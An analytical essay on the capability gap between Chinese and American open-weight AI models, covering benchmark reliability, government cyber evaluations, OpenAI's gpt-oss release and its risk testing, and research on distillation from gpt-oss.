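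American developers have the same incentives to tune their models for benchmarks. Inflated scores for Chinese models will lead an analyst to underestimate how much an American release helps China, while inflated scores for the American model will lead to an overestimate. An outsider can't assume that these errors cancel when a company publishes its own results alongside the weights.

The testers' choices also affect the scores. CAISI ran every model with the same software for using tools and the same limits on how much text it could process, which makes the comparison fair but may suit some models better than others. It found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. As precautions, CAISI committed to its set of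 benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score to rule out a faulty installation.

Two analysts using identical scores can report different lags if they measure on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in a month, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The lag rises by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then drops suddenly. Rankings can also mislead, because passing one famous American model is a much weaker achievement than matching the best. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Kimi had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro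 Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Most general estimates of the gap for 2026 range from two to eight months. The lower estimates rely heavily on public benchmarks and the developers' own figures. The higher ones seem more believable for difficult, multi-step work because they come from tests that labs had less chance to prepare for.

### Hacking

Governments have tested Chinese models most closely on hacking, where the gap has also narrowed fastest. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

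The estimate rests on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, ranging in difficulty from novice level with some technical background to expert level with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. The second is a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to attack by itself. On one of these, called "The Last Ones", an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them, and they don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

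CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 agree on cyber ability. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, while its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. China's best open model was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The next test suggested that open models had not yet done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. In each task, the model has to turn a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24%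 for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

The difference was starkest for the most serious result, an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The simulated network had no defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

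Within weeks Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and several testers found a marked improvement. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai itself reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, but it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

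*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and has an interest in how governments regulate open weights, so other measurements are useful. Epoch's cyber index scores GLM-5.3 at 160, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The newest closed models had reached 171 by October.

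Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate of 6 to 7 months on these scores. Epoch counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. Counting from its release gives a lag of roughly four to five months, which is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. Epoch's results give no sign that the gap had widened since the summer, and some of its scores come from only a few tests.

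In August 2025 the American release gpt-oss was better at hacking than DeepSeek's models. By October 2026 a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, led all open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, so an American release had to beat it to add to what open models could already do at hacking. A release as capable as the best closed models would still beat it by a wide margin.

### What developers and military researchers choose

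Benchmarks are an indirect way to find out whether Chinese users need American models. Another way is to look at which models they use. By September 2025, most new derivatives on Hugging Face were already built on Chinese models. This fits the parity argument, since a developer who builds on Qwen evidently finds it good enough for the job. But the figure covers developers worldwide, not just those in China, and it counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a serious product.

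A model's popularity also depends only loosely on its capability. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks in CAISI's tests, but it had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own. One likely reason is that gpt-oss is far easier to run. Price also matters. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese company might choose DeepSeek for its price alone, even if it considered the American model better.

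Military research has the same ambiguity. The researchers who built ChatBIT on an early Llama may have started before good Chinese alternatives existed, or they may have wanted a small model. Their choice shows that Llama was useful to them, but one can't tell whether it sped them up without knowing when they began and which Chinese models of similar size they could have used instead.

If military institutes moved from Llama to DeepSeek or Qwen, that would suggest that domestic models now meet their needs. It wouldn't show that those models are as good, because an army has strong reasons to prefer a domestic supplier, which it can hold to a contract and ask for secret modifications. Procurement notices are also limited evidence because they record what a buyer wants, not what it ends up using. Scientific papers come out long after the work began, so the models they name can be a generation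 or two old, and authors often name a model only because they compared their own system with it.

All these counts are least informative about the labs that matter most for marginal acceleration. DeepSeek would need to download Ergo only once to study it or use it as a teacher for distillation, and that download would not stand out among many thousands of others.

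## The gpt-oss release of August 2025

OpenAI tested the parity argument before it released gpt-oss. It compared the larger model with three Chinese open-weight models, and the results helped persuade the company to go ahead. OpenAI was worried about misuse, above all biological attacks and cyberattacks, and did not ask whether the release would help a Chinese lab build better models. Much of the debate about that question took place on blogs and in their comment sections.

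### What OpenAI released

The two gpt-oss models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Both have a mixture-of-experts design and an Apache 2.0 licence. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time and the smaller uses 3.6 billion. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion, which makes it much slower and more expensive to run.

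Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about six weeks on a cluster of 2,000. The smaller model needed a little over a tenth as many. Mowshowitz calculated that training the larger model would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices, close to the roughly $6 million people had quoted for DeepSeek's models.

The NTIA worried that a foreign company could download an American model and avoid the cost of training one. With gpt-oss this saving is small, at least for a company like Alibaba. Mowshowitz thinks the main expense is collecting the data and working out how to train on it, and OpenAI kept its data and most of those details private. Anyone can study the network's design, but it seems to contain little that is new. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes called gpt-oss probably the most standard model of its kind ever made.

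The day after the release, Willison (2025) noted that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had rated gpt-oss-120b the best American open-weight model and the best from any country that ran on a single H100. It ranked below the Chinese models R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, which scored 59 and 64 on the firm's index.

### Two questions about danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety rules, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a danger level called "High". A model is High in biology if it gives novices real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent, a closed model from July 2025, as High in biology.

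As released, gpt-oss fell short of High in all three areas. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI also asked whether a capable attacker could train gpt-oss to the High level in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The High level is an absolute limit, so the strength of Chinese models does not affect it. Only the comparison with other open models relies on the parity argument. Mowshowitz thought it was right to have both limits, provided that OpenAI would really have withheld the model after a bad result.

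In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI further trained copies of the larger model to find out what an attacker could achieve. They tried to make one copy as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They used OpenAI's strongest training methods and made sure refusals didn't hide what the copies could do. OpenAI did not release these copies.

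The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither copy reached High. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. He still saw about a 25% chance that people would later decide the model had been High, but he thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

### Biology, test by test

Wallace and colleagues compared the copy with extra biology training to three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results on OpenAI's four main tests.

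| Test | What the model has to do | gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that few people outside the field have | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers to questions about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
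| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | Clearly better than all three |

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this release. Biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories that weren't available online. They introduced a mistake into each procedure, described the failed result, and asked what had gone wrong. Even the ordinary gpt-oss, without the extra training, beat every Chinese model on this test by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI set its warning level at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among twelve human experts, and every model scored below it.

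This lead probably isn't due to the questions being private. Chinese models often do worse on private tests, but the Tacit Knowledge questions were also unpublished, and Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss on those.

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, on four outside tests. These covered work with human pathogens, molecular biology methods, problems in virology experiments, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the specially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

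OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were released during its testing. Its conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models in biology rests largely on those two later models. Qwen3 Thinking came out only eleven days before gpt-oss. If OpenAI had been ready to release gpt-oss in June, its best evidence would have been a Chinese model that scored several points lower.

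Even if gpt-oss had come out in June, it would have been ahead of the Chinese models for a month or two at most, because Kimi K2 came out in July.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training that the Chinese models did not get, and on some tests only gpt-oss had a web browser. Both differences favour gpt-oss, which makes the main conclusion safer, because a Chinese model that comes close to gpt-oss without the extra training would presumably do at least as well with it. The unequal treatment may also have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench and on SecureBio's tests.

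The scores are noisy too. Wallace and colleagues warn that some margins of error are several percentage points wide, about the size of the lead over R1-0528. A tester's setup can matter even more. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, while CAISI later measured 42.6%. A 3-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better when two groups testing the same model can differ by 20 points.

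OpenAI also judged added risk by test scores alone. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model could add risk in other ways, such as by being easier to run or fine-tune, and that the small risks from successive releases can add up. Mowshowitz similarly pointed out that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so gpt-oss was much cheaper and easier to run even where Kimi K2 matched it.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3, not with Chinese models, because it reasoned that even its most capable released models were well below High in this area. The gpt-oss copy with extra hacking training scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level competition problems. No model succeeded without hints in tests on five simulated networks.

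These results are good evidence that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in hacking. They don't show whether it was better at hacking than R1 or Qwen3, which the parity argument depends on, because OpenAI left the Chinese models out of its hacking tests. Those models may well have been behind, given DeepSeek's weaker hacking scores in CAISI's tests.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to check its method. METR read an early draft, descriptions of the training data, and records of the same kind of experiment on an older model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, although the table in METR's review adds up to eight. In total, OpenAI received 22 recommendations from outside reviewers and acted on 11.

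Some of the advice improved the tests. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had scored below the experts, so a model's danger rating could depend heavily on it. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it and reran all the models. It also added training data on faulty laboratory procedures to give its copy of gpt-oss a fair chance of doing well.

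METR was less satisfied with the definition of High, because OpenAI has not published the scores a model would need to reach it. When METR raised this again after the release, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Without them, outsiders can check how gpt-oss performed but can't tell how close it came to High.

The review was also limited to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

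METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in the tests, such as, in METR's example, a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result. A leading Chinese AI lab has far more resources than such a start-up, so METR's review does not support the claim that gpt-oss gave China nothing.

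### The imagined attacker and a Chinese lab

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who has technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker has to start with a model that another developer has published. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had each already trained a comparable model, so they don't need to.

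This makes a lab harder to help, since it starts from a higher level, but a lab can also do far more with the weights. An attacker would probably try to make gpt-oss itself more dangerous, and OpenAI measured how dangerous it could become. A lab would be more likely to use gpt-oss to improve another model. For example, it could have gpt-oss write solutions to a million mathematics problems and train its own larger model on the correct ones.

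Researchers could estimate that benefit by training two copies of a Qwen model, one on solutions from gpt-oss and one on solutions from Qwen's own models, and comparing their performance. OpenAI reported no such experiment and had no particular reason to run one, because its safety rules concern severe harm, not which country leads in AI.

AI self-improvement is the part of those rules most relevant to acceleration. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on it less thoroughly than on biology and hacking. The company made no specially trained copy, because it thought the model was far from High and had already practised many software and research tasks during its original training. In the tests, models had to repair faults in software, reproduce changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's own code, and replicate published AI research. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini still performed best, though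 gpt-oss was only two percentage points behind o4-mini at reproducing the code changes.

This comparison includes no Chinese model, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better than Qwen3 at the work that would speed up a lab. The High level doesn't show this either, because a model reaches it only if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model well below that level could still be more useful than anything a Chinese lab had. The best sign of parity comes from CAISI's software test, where R1-0528 scored 2 points higher than gpt-oss.

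### Mowshowitz's forecast

A few days after the release, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had overlooked the main practical downside, which was that rivals could distill the model or study it to reverse-engineer OpenAI's training methods. The model card discusses neither possibility. He called the release a "huge mistake" even leaving misuse aside.

The argument is mostly about training data. A lab can train another model on the reasoning that gpt-oss writes out, and gpt-oss can produce this text quickly because it uses few parameters at a time. By parameter count alone, each word takes about a seventh of the computation that R1 needs and less than a quarter of what the large Qwen3 model needs. Mowshowitz also expected Chinese companies to build products directly on gpt-oss or combine it with their own models. OpenAI had published a guide to fine-tuning it.

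He said that it would be "highly unsurprising" if events then went as follows:

1. Chinese companies rush to distil gpt-oss, build on it and work out much of what OpenAI did to train it.
2. They release a great many new models in the following months.
3. The gap between Chinese and American models narrows.
4. People cite the new models as proof that China is catching up and that American export controls have failed.

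Most of this forecast could come true even if gpt-oss made no difference. Chinese labs had released Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in the four months before it, and there was no reason to expect them to stop. A narrower gap a year later would therefore fit the opposite account as well as Mowshowitz's. A better test of his argument is whether Chinese labs went on to train on gpt-oss, which is the first step in the forecast.

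Mowshowitz also quoted an estimate by OpenAI's o3-Pro model that gpt-oss would cut roughly a year from the time capabilities take to spread. The model also gave a 55% chance that China would match GPT-4-class models six to nine months sooner as a result.

### The reply on LessWrong

Mowshowitz's post also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site, where a commenter who had tried both gpt-oss models pointed out that Chinese labs had already matched GPT-4 in 2024, so gpt-oss could hardly have helped them do it sooner. Mowshowitz answered that he had noticed most of the errors in the AI-written assessments. He concluded from the assessments only that the gpt-oss models would matter if they were real improvements, and he did not assume they were.

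The commenter's main objection was that Chinese labs had no use for what gpt-oss produces. Alibaba already had an open Qwen model that did about as well on the benchmarks where gpt-oss looked strong, and was much better at everything else. gpt-oss is smaller and faster, but its speed doesn't help a lab that doesn't want its data. Alibaba also had its own established methods for distillation and reinforcement learning, and the commenter thought DeepSeek and others did too. R1 had already been providing full reasoning text since January.

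The reply described gpt-oss as having just enough narrow skill to do well on the usual tests, and very little knowledge of the world. When the commenter asked who Zvi Mowshowitz was, gpt-oss described a reviewer and designer of board games and invented a career for him. Qwen3 got the outline right but made up some of the details.

OpenAI's figures support the complaint about knowledge. It reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 17% of SimpleQA's roughly four thousand short factual questions correctly and 78% incorrectly. Another user's post, *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*, describes a role-play test in which the model had to act as an AI assistant in a fictional company. More than half the time it continued the story as the wrong character, while Kimi K2 and a small Qwen model handled the task correctly. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had made a similar mistake in an earlier version of the test,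 so the cause may be how OpenAI trains its reasoning models.

Other users had better experiences. One programmer quoted by Mowshowitz compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen3 and found it clearly the smartest. Some of the bad reports may come from faulty installations. On one benchmark, a tester got 35.5% from gpt-oss-120b through one set of hosting companies and 40.2% through another.

The commenter also expected gpt-oss to be hard to fine-tune because it performed worse after small changes in the format of its input. Extra training by OpenAI clearly improved the model's biology scores, though Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to fewer refusals and better use of a web browser. Extra training in hacking made almost no difference. OpenAI has its own tools and knows exactly how it trained the model, so a Chinese lab might find fine-tuning harder.

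The poor factual knowledge of gpt-oss matters less for distillation than it might seem. The model is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a lab generating training data can check the answers automatically and discard the wrong ones. But Qwen3 was already strong in those subjects, so the commenter's basic point still holds. A second teacher model at about the same level would probably have added little for Alibaba.

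The following week, Mowshowitz (2025) accepted much of this in his newsletter, *AI #129*. He wrote that gpt-oss wouldn't matter at all if it wasn't good enough to distil or to use in any other way. He still worried that it might solve some particular problem well enough for other models to learn the solution from it, even if hardly anyone wanted to use gpt-oss. One candidate was checking computer code, where he thought it did push open models forward on a test called REFUTE. The CAISI results suggest hacking as another.

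The commenter had the stronger argument on distillation, at least for labs that already had strong models. The reply was weaker on reverse engineering. It showed that some of the engineering techniques in the model card were already public, including fast low-level code that OpenAI had released around April. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those behind o3, so a specialist who studied thousands of gpt-oss's reasoning texts might learn something about those methods that R1's texts wouldn't reveal. Neither Mowshowitz nor the commenter had evidence of how much a specialist could learn this way.

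## What a release can still teach a lab that has matched it

In August 2025, neither Mowshowitz nor the commenter on LessWrong could cite an experiment on whether gpt-oss was useful to a lab that already had an equally good model. Researchers, many of them in China, have since run several. They found that a model can be a useful teacher without being better than the model it teaches, so a release's usefulness doesn't depend only on its performance. The help still looks small for the leading Chinese labs, mostly because their own models can do the same job.

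### How distillation works

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher answers a large set of problems and the student trains on the answers, including the reasoning text, or trace, that leads up to each one. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step they give every token in their vocabulary a probability and then pick one. Training raises the probability that the student gives to the tokens the teacher wrote. For a problem x and a teacher's answer y, it reduces this quantity:

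loss = −log p_student(y | x)

The Alibaba Cloud report *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a student model on a teacher's sampled answers is an approximation. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, but there are too many to list, so one sampled answer stands in for the rest. If that answer contains a token to which the teacher gave a low probability, the student learns to favour the token anyway.

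A second method trains the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher gives "therefore" 60%, "so" 30% and "but" 1%. The teacher's text shows only the word it picked, while the probabilities also show that "so" was a good alternative and "but" was not. The student learns much more from each token this way.

Both methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes, and small deviations can build up over a long solution. The third method therefore starts with the student's attempt. The student writes a solution, and the teacher scores each token:

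signal = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the figures are reversed, the signal is +2.3. In a simpler variant, Yan and colleagues cut off the student's attempt partway through and have the teacher finish it.

Open weights matter most for the second and third methods. Yan and colleagues point out that many closed models return the probabilities of the tokens they write, but usually not the probabilities they would give to a student's text. A lab with the weights can compute both. But the teacher and student generally need to split text into the same tokens, and gpt-oss and Qwen split it differently. Although OpenAI published the gpt-oss vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a lab can't easily switch an existing model to it. A Chinese lab's own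 older models are therefore much more convenient teachers for these two methods.

### Why a weaker teacher can help

The formula for the gain from a release, max(0, W − R), gives zero whenever the released model is no better than the rival's own. Several experiments since 2024 have shown how a model can still be useful as a teacher when it is no better than the model it teaches.

One reason is that a smaller model can write more solutions with the same amount of computation. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared two Google models as teachers of mathematics, one with 9 billion parameters and a stronger one with 27 billion. The smaller model needs about a third of the computation per token, so it wrote three solutions for each one by the larger model. The study kept only solutions with the right final answer. On a standard set of competition problems,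 at the lower of two computing budgets, the smaller model solved 11% more of the problems at least once and found 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. However, the share of its solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning was 7 percentage points higher.

They then trained the 27-billion-parameter model on each set. It improved more from the weaker model's solutions than from its own, by 5.8% at the lower budget and 4.3% at the higher one, which shows that a model can learn from an inferior one. But the stronger model's solutions were better training data when both models wrote the same number, and slightly better when there was no answer key. Results for programming were mixed.

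The larger gpt-oss model uses only 5.1 billion parameters at a time, so it can write about seven solutions with the computation R1 needs to write one. But by the end of July 2025, Alibaba had a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters that used only about 3 billion at a time. A lab that wanted to generate solutions with little computation therefore already had a model that needed less than gpt-oss.

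A weaker model can also help train a stronger one by supplying answers to compare. In preference tuning, a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one in each pair. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried this with pairs in which both answers came from models weaker than the one being trained. Imitating the better answers lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference tuning on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

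A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows why. They took a small Llama model that wrote about six bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81. The model had learned to add headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example. In a larger experiment, they improved an American model, Tülu 3, by training it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The result matched the original Tülu 3 recipe, which had relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge.

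This result suggests that a lab like Alibaba doesn't need an American release. The method requires only two models, one reliably better than the other, and Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes.

How well a teacher suits its student matters too. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained five small models on answers from 20 teachers. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost every student, and students tended to do better with teachers from their own model family. GPT-4 did worst of the seven teachers in one comparison, but Xu and colleagues suspect this was because its answers were shorter and the automated graders gave higher scores to long ones.

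*TraceForge* (2026) contains a more extreme example with current models. Its experimenters kept the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and changed only the model that wrote the reasoning leading up to them. The student scored 59% and 60% on two programming tests when trained on reasoning in the style of its own model family, but only 4% and 7% when trained on the other reasoning. The teacher's ability was the same in both cases. Scores as low as 4% and 7% suggest that the unsuitable reasoning damaged the student, so a difference this large is probably not typical.

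None of this shows that two teachers are better than one. Bansal and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between their two Google models, and the mixture did worse than a single source in two of three set-ups. They suggest that two styles may be harder to learn than one.

### gpt-oss as a teacher

The most direct test of what gpt-oss could add would compare it with Qwen's own models as a teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), mostly from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came close to running this test in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 teacher models each solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's reasoning traces.

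The larger gpt-oss was one of the worst teachers. A Qwen3 student with 14 billion parameters scored 66.7 after training on gpt-oss's traces, 71.8 with those of the largest Qwen3 and 77.2 with those of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The 30-billion model was a better teacher than gpt-oss for all five students, by 8 to 12 points. It was also slightly better at mathematics, but a teacher's own skill did not explain the results in general. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was a better teacher than gpt-oss for every student, although it scored a point lower than gpt-oss on the same tests.

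Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about gpt-oss in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. Several of them work on LongCat, the language models of the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Their experiment is almost a direct test of the parity argument because it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which had roughly matched it in August 2025. Both models solved the same set of about 500,000 problems, and the team kept only the reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. All four student models did better when trained on gpt-oss's traces, the three Qwen models by about 5 points and the Llama model by 21.

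Two students appear in both studies, which makes the conflict easy to see. The studies used different tests, so only the comparison between teachers within each study is meaningful.

| Student | Li: R1 traces | Li: gpt-oss traces | Yang: R1 traces | Yang: gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 47.3 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 15.2 |

The most likely explanation is the amount of data. Li and colleagues used a hundred times as many problems. Both teams found that students have trouble predicting what gpt-oss will write, so a few thousand examples may not be enough for them to learn its style. Yang and colleagues propose measuring this by dividing the average rank of the teacher's tokens among the student's candidates by their average surprise (−log of their probability). A token that the student ranked second with a 10% probability scores 2 /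 2.3, or about 0.9, while one that it ranked fortieth with a 1% probability scores 40 / 4.6, or about 8.7. Good traces have low values because they contain tokens that the student gives a low probability but still ranks near the top. For one student, the smaller gpt-oss had the highest value of the six teachers compared.

A large lab has all the problems it needs, so Li and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to what such a lab could get from gpt-oss. But their study didn't include a Qwen teacher, and Qwen teachers did best for most students in the other study. So gpt-oss could be a better teacher than R1 and still add nothing to what Alibaba has.

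To find the cause of the difference, Li and colleagues also had another model label each step in the traces. They found that gpt-oss follows one line of deduction to its end, while R1 keeps starting new ideas without developing them. The student models reproduced their teachers' patterns. When random steps were deleted from the traces, models trained on gpt-oss traces got much worse and those trained on R1 traces hardly changed, which suggests that many of R1's steps were redundant. Neither longer training nor allowing the students longer outputs closed the gap.

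They then removed the R1 traces that branched most often. Students trained on the rest improved by an average of 3.6 points across five tests, which is most of the 5-point gap for the Qwen students if the figures are comparable. So a Chinese team studied gpt-oss's reasoning and used what it learned to get more out of a Chinese model. This is the kind of learning that Mowshowitz worried about but had no evidence for. However, the team learned only how gpt-oss reasons, not how OpenAI trained it to reason that way.

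Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud provide the clearest documented case of a Chinese company distilling gpt-oss. They used the larger gpt-oss model as the main teacher for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 448,000 examples from mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following. They started with gpt-oss's most predictable answers, then used more varied ones, and finally used answers in which gpt-oss completed the student's unfinished attempts. When choosing examples, they favoured sentences to which gpt-oss assigned a high probability and the student a low one, because such sentences appeared more often in correct solutions.

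The student's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 47.4 to 83.3. That rise overstates what gpt-oss contributed, because the starting model did not write long reasoning. Alibaba's own reasoning version of the same small model already scored 81.3, so the gain over that version was 2 points. The gain in programming was larger, 67.5 against 55.2 on one test. Part of that gain may come from the new training method rather than the choice of teacher. The team also tried a newer Qwen model as the teacher and got roughly similar mathematics results, but with half as many examples, so the two teachers can't be compared fairly.

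To use gpt-oss, the team also had to filter out answers containing attempted calls to outside tools, rewrite the markers that separate reasoning from the final answer, and remove repetitive passages. Such work reduces the time a release saves, though it is minor for a team this skilled.

Other researchers have chosen gpt-oss when Chinese teacher models were available. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) uses gpt-oss as the standard teacher for a Qwen3 student, with R1-0528 and the largest Qwen3 as alternatives. The LessWrong commenter's claim that Chinese labs would have no use for gpt-oss's output was therefore too strong, at least for research teams.

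These student models are all small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the tests are in mathematics. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a flagship model such as Kimi K2, so the results don't show how many months a leading lab would gain.

### Where the large gains come from

Such experiments may well exaggerate how much a leading lab needs a teacher, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, which a program checks. Another model's traces have no direct part in this stage, but they are useful before it. If a model never solves a problem, training has no successful attempts to reinforce, and some practice on good traces makes the first successes more likely.

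A lab can get those first successes without a foreign teacher model. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1, called R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to reason, though the process was less efficient and its writing was untidy. A lab can also have its own model try each problem many times, train it on the correct attempts, and repeat. gpt-oss's answers don't help with the harder parts of reinforcement learning, which are building a wide range of tasks, writing checks that a model can pass only by doing the task, and keeping the training stable.

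Imitation is also limited by the teacher model's ability, but reinforcement learning isn't. The Alibaba Cloud student scored 83.3 on the AIME, while OpenAI reports 92.5 for its teacher, gpt-oss. A small model can gain a lot from imitating gpt-oss, but a lab whose best model is already nearly as good has much less to gain.

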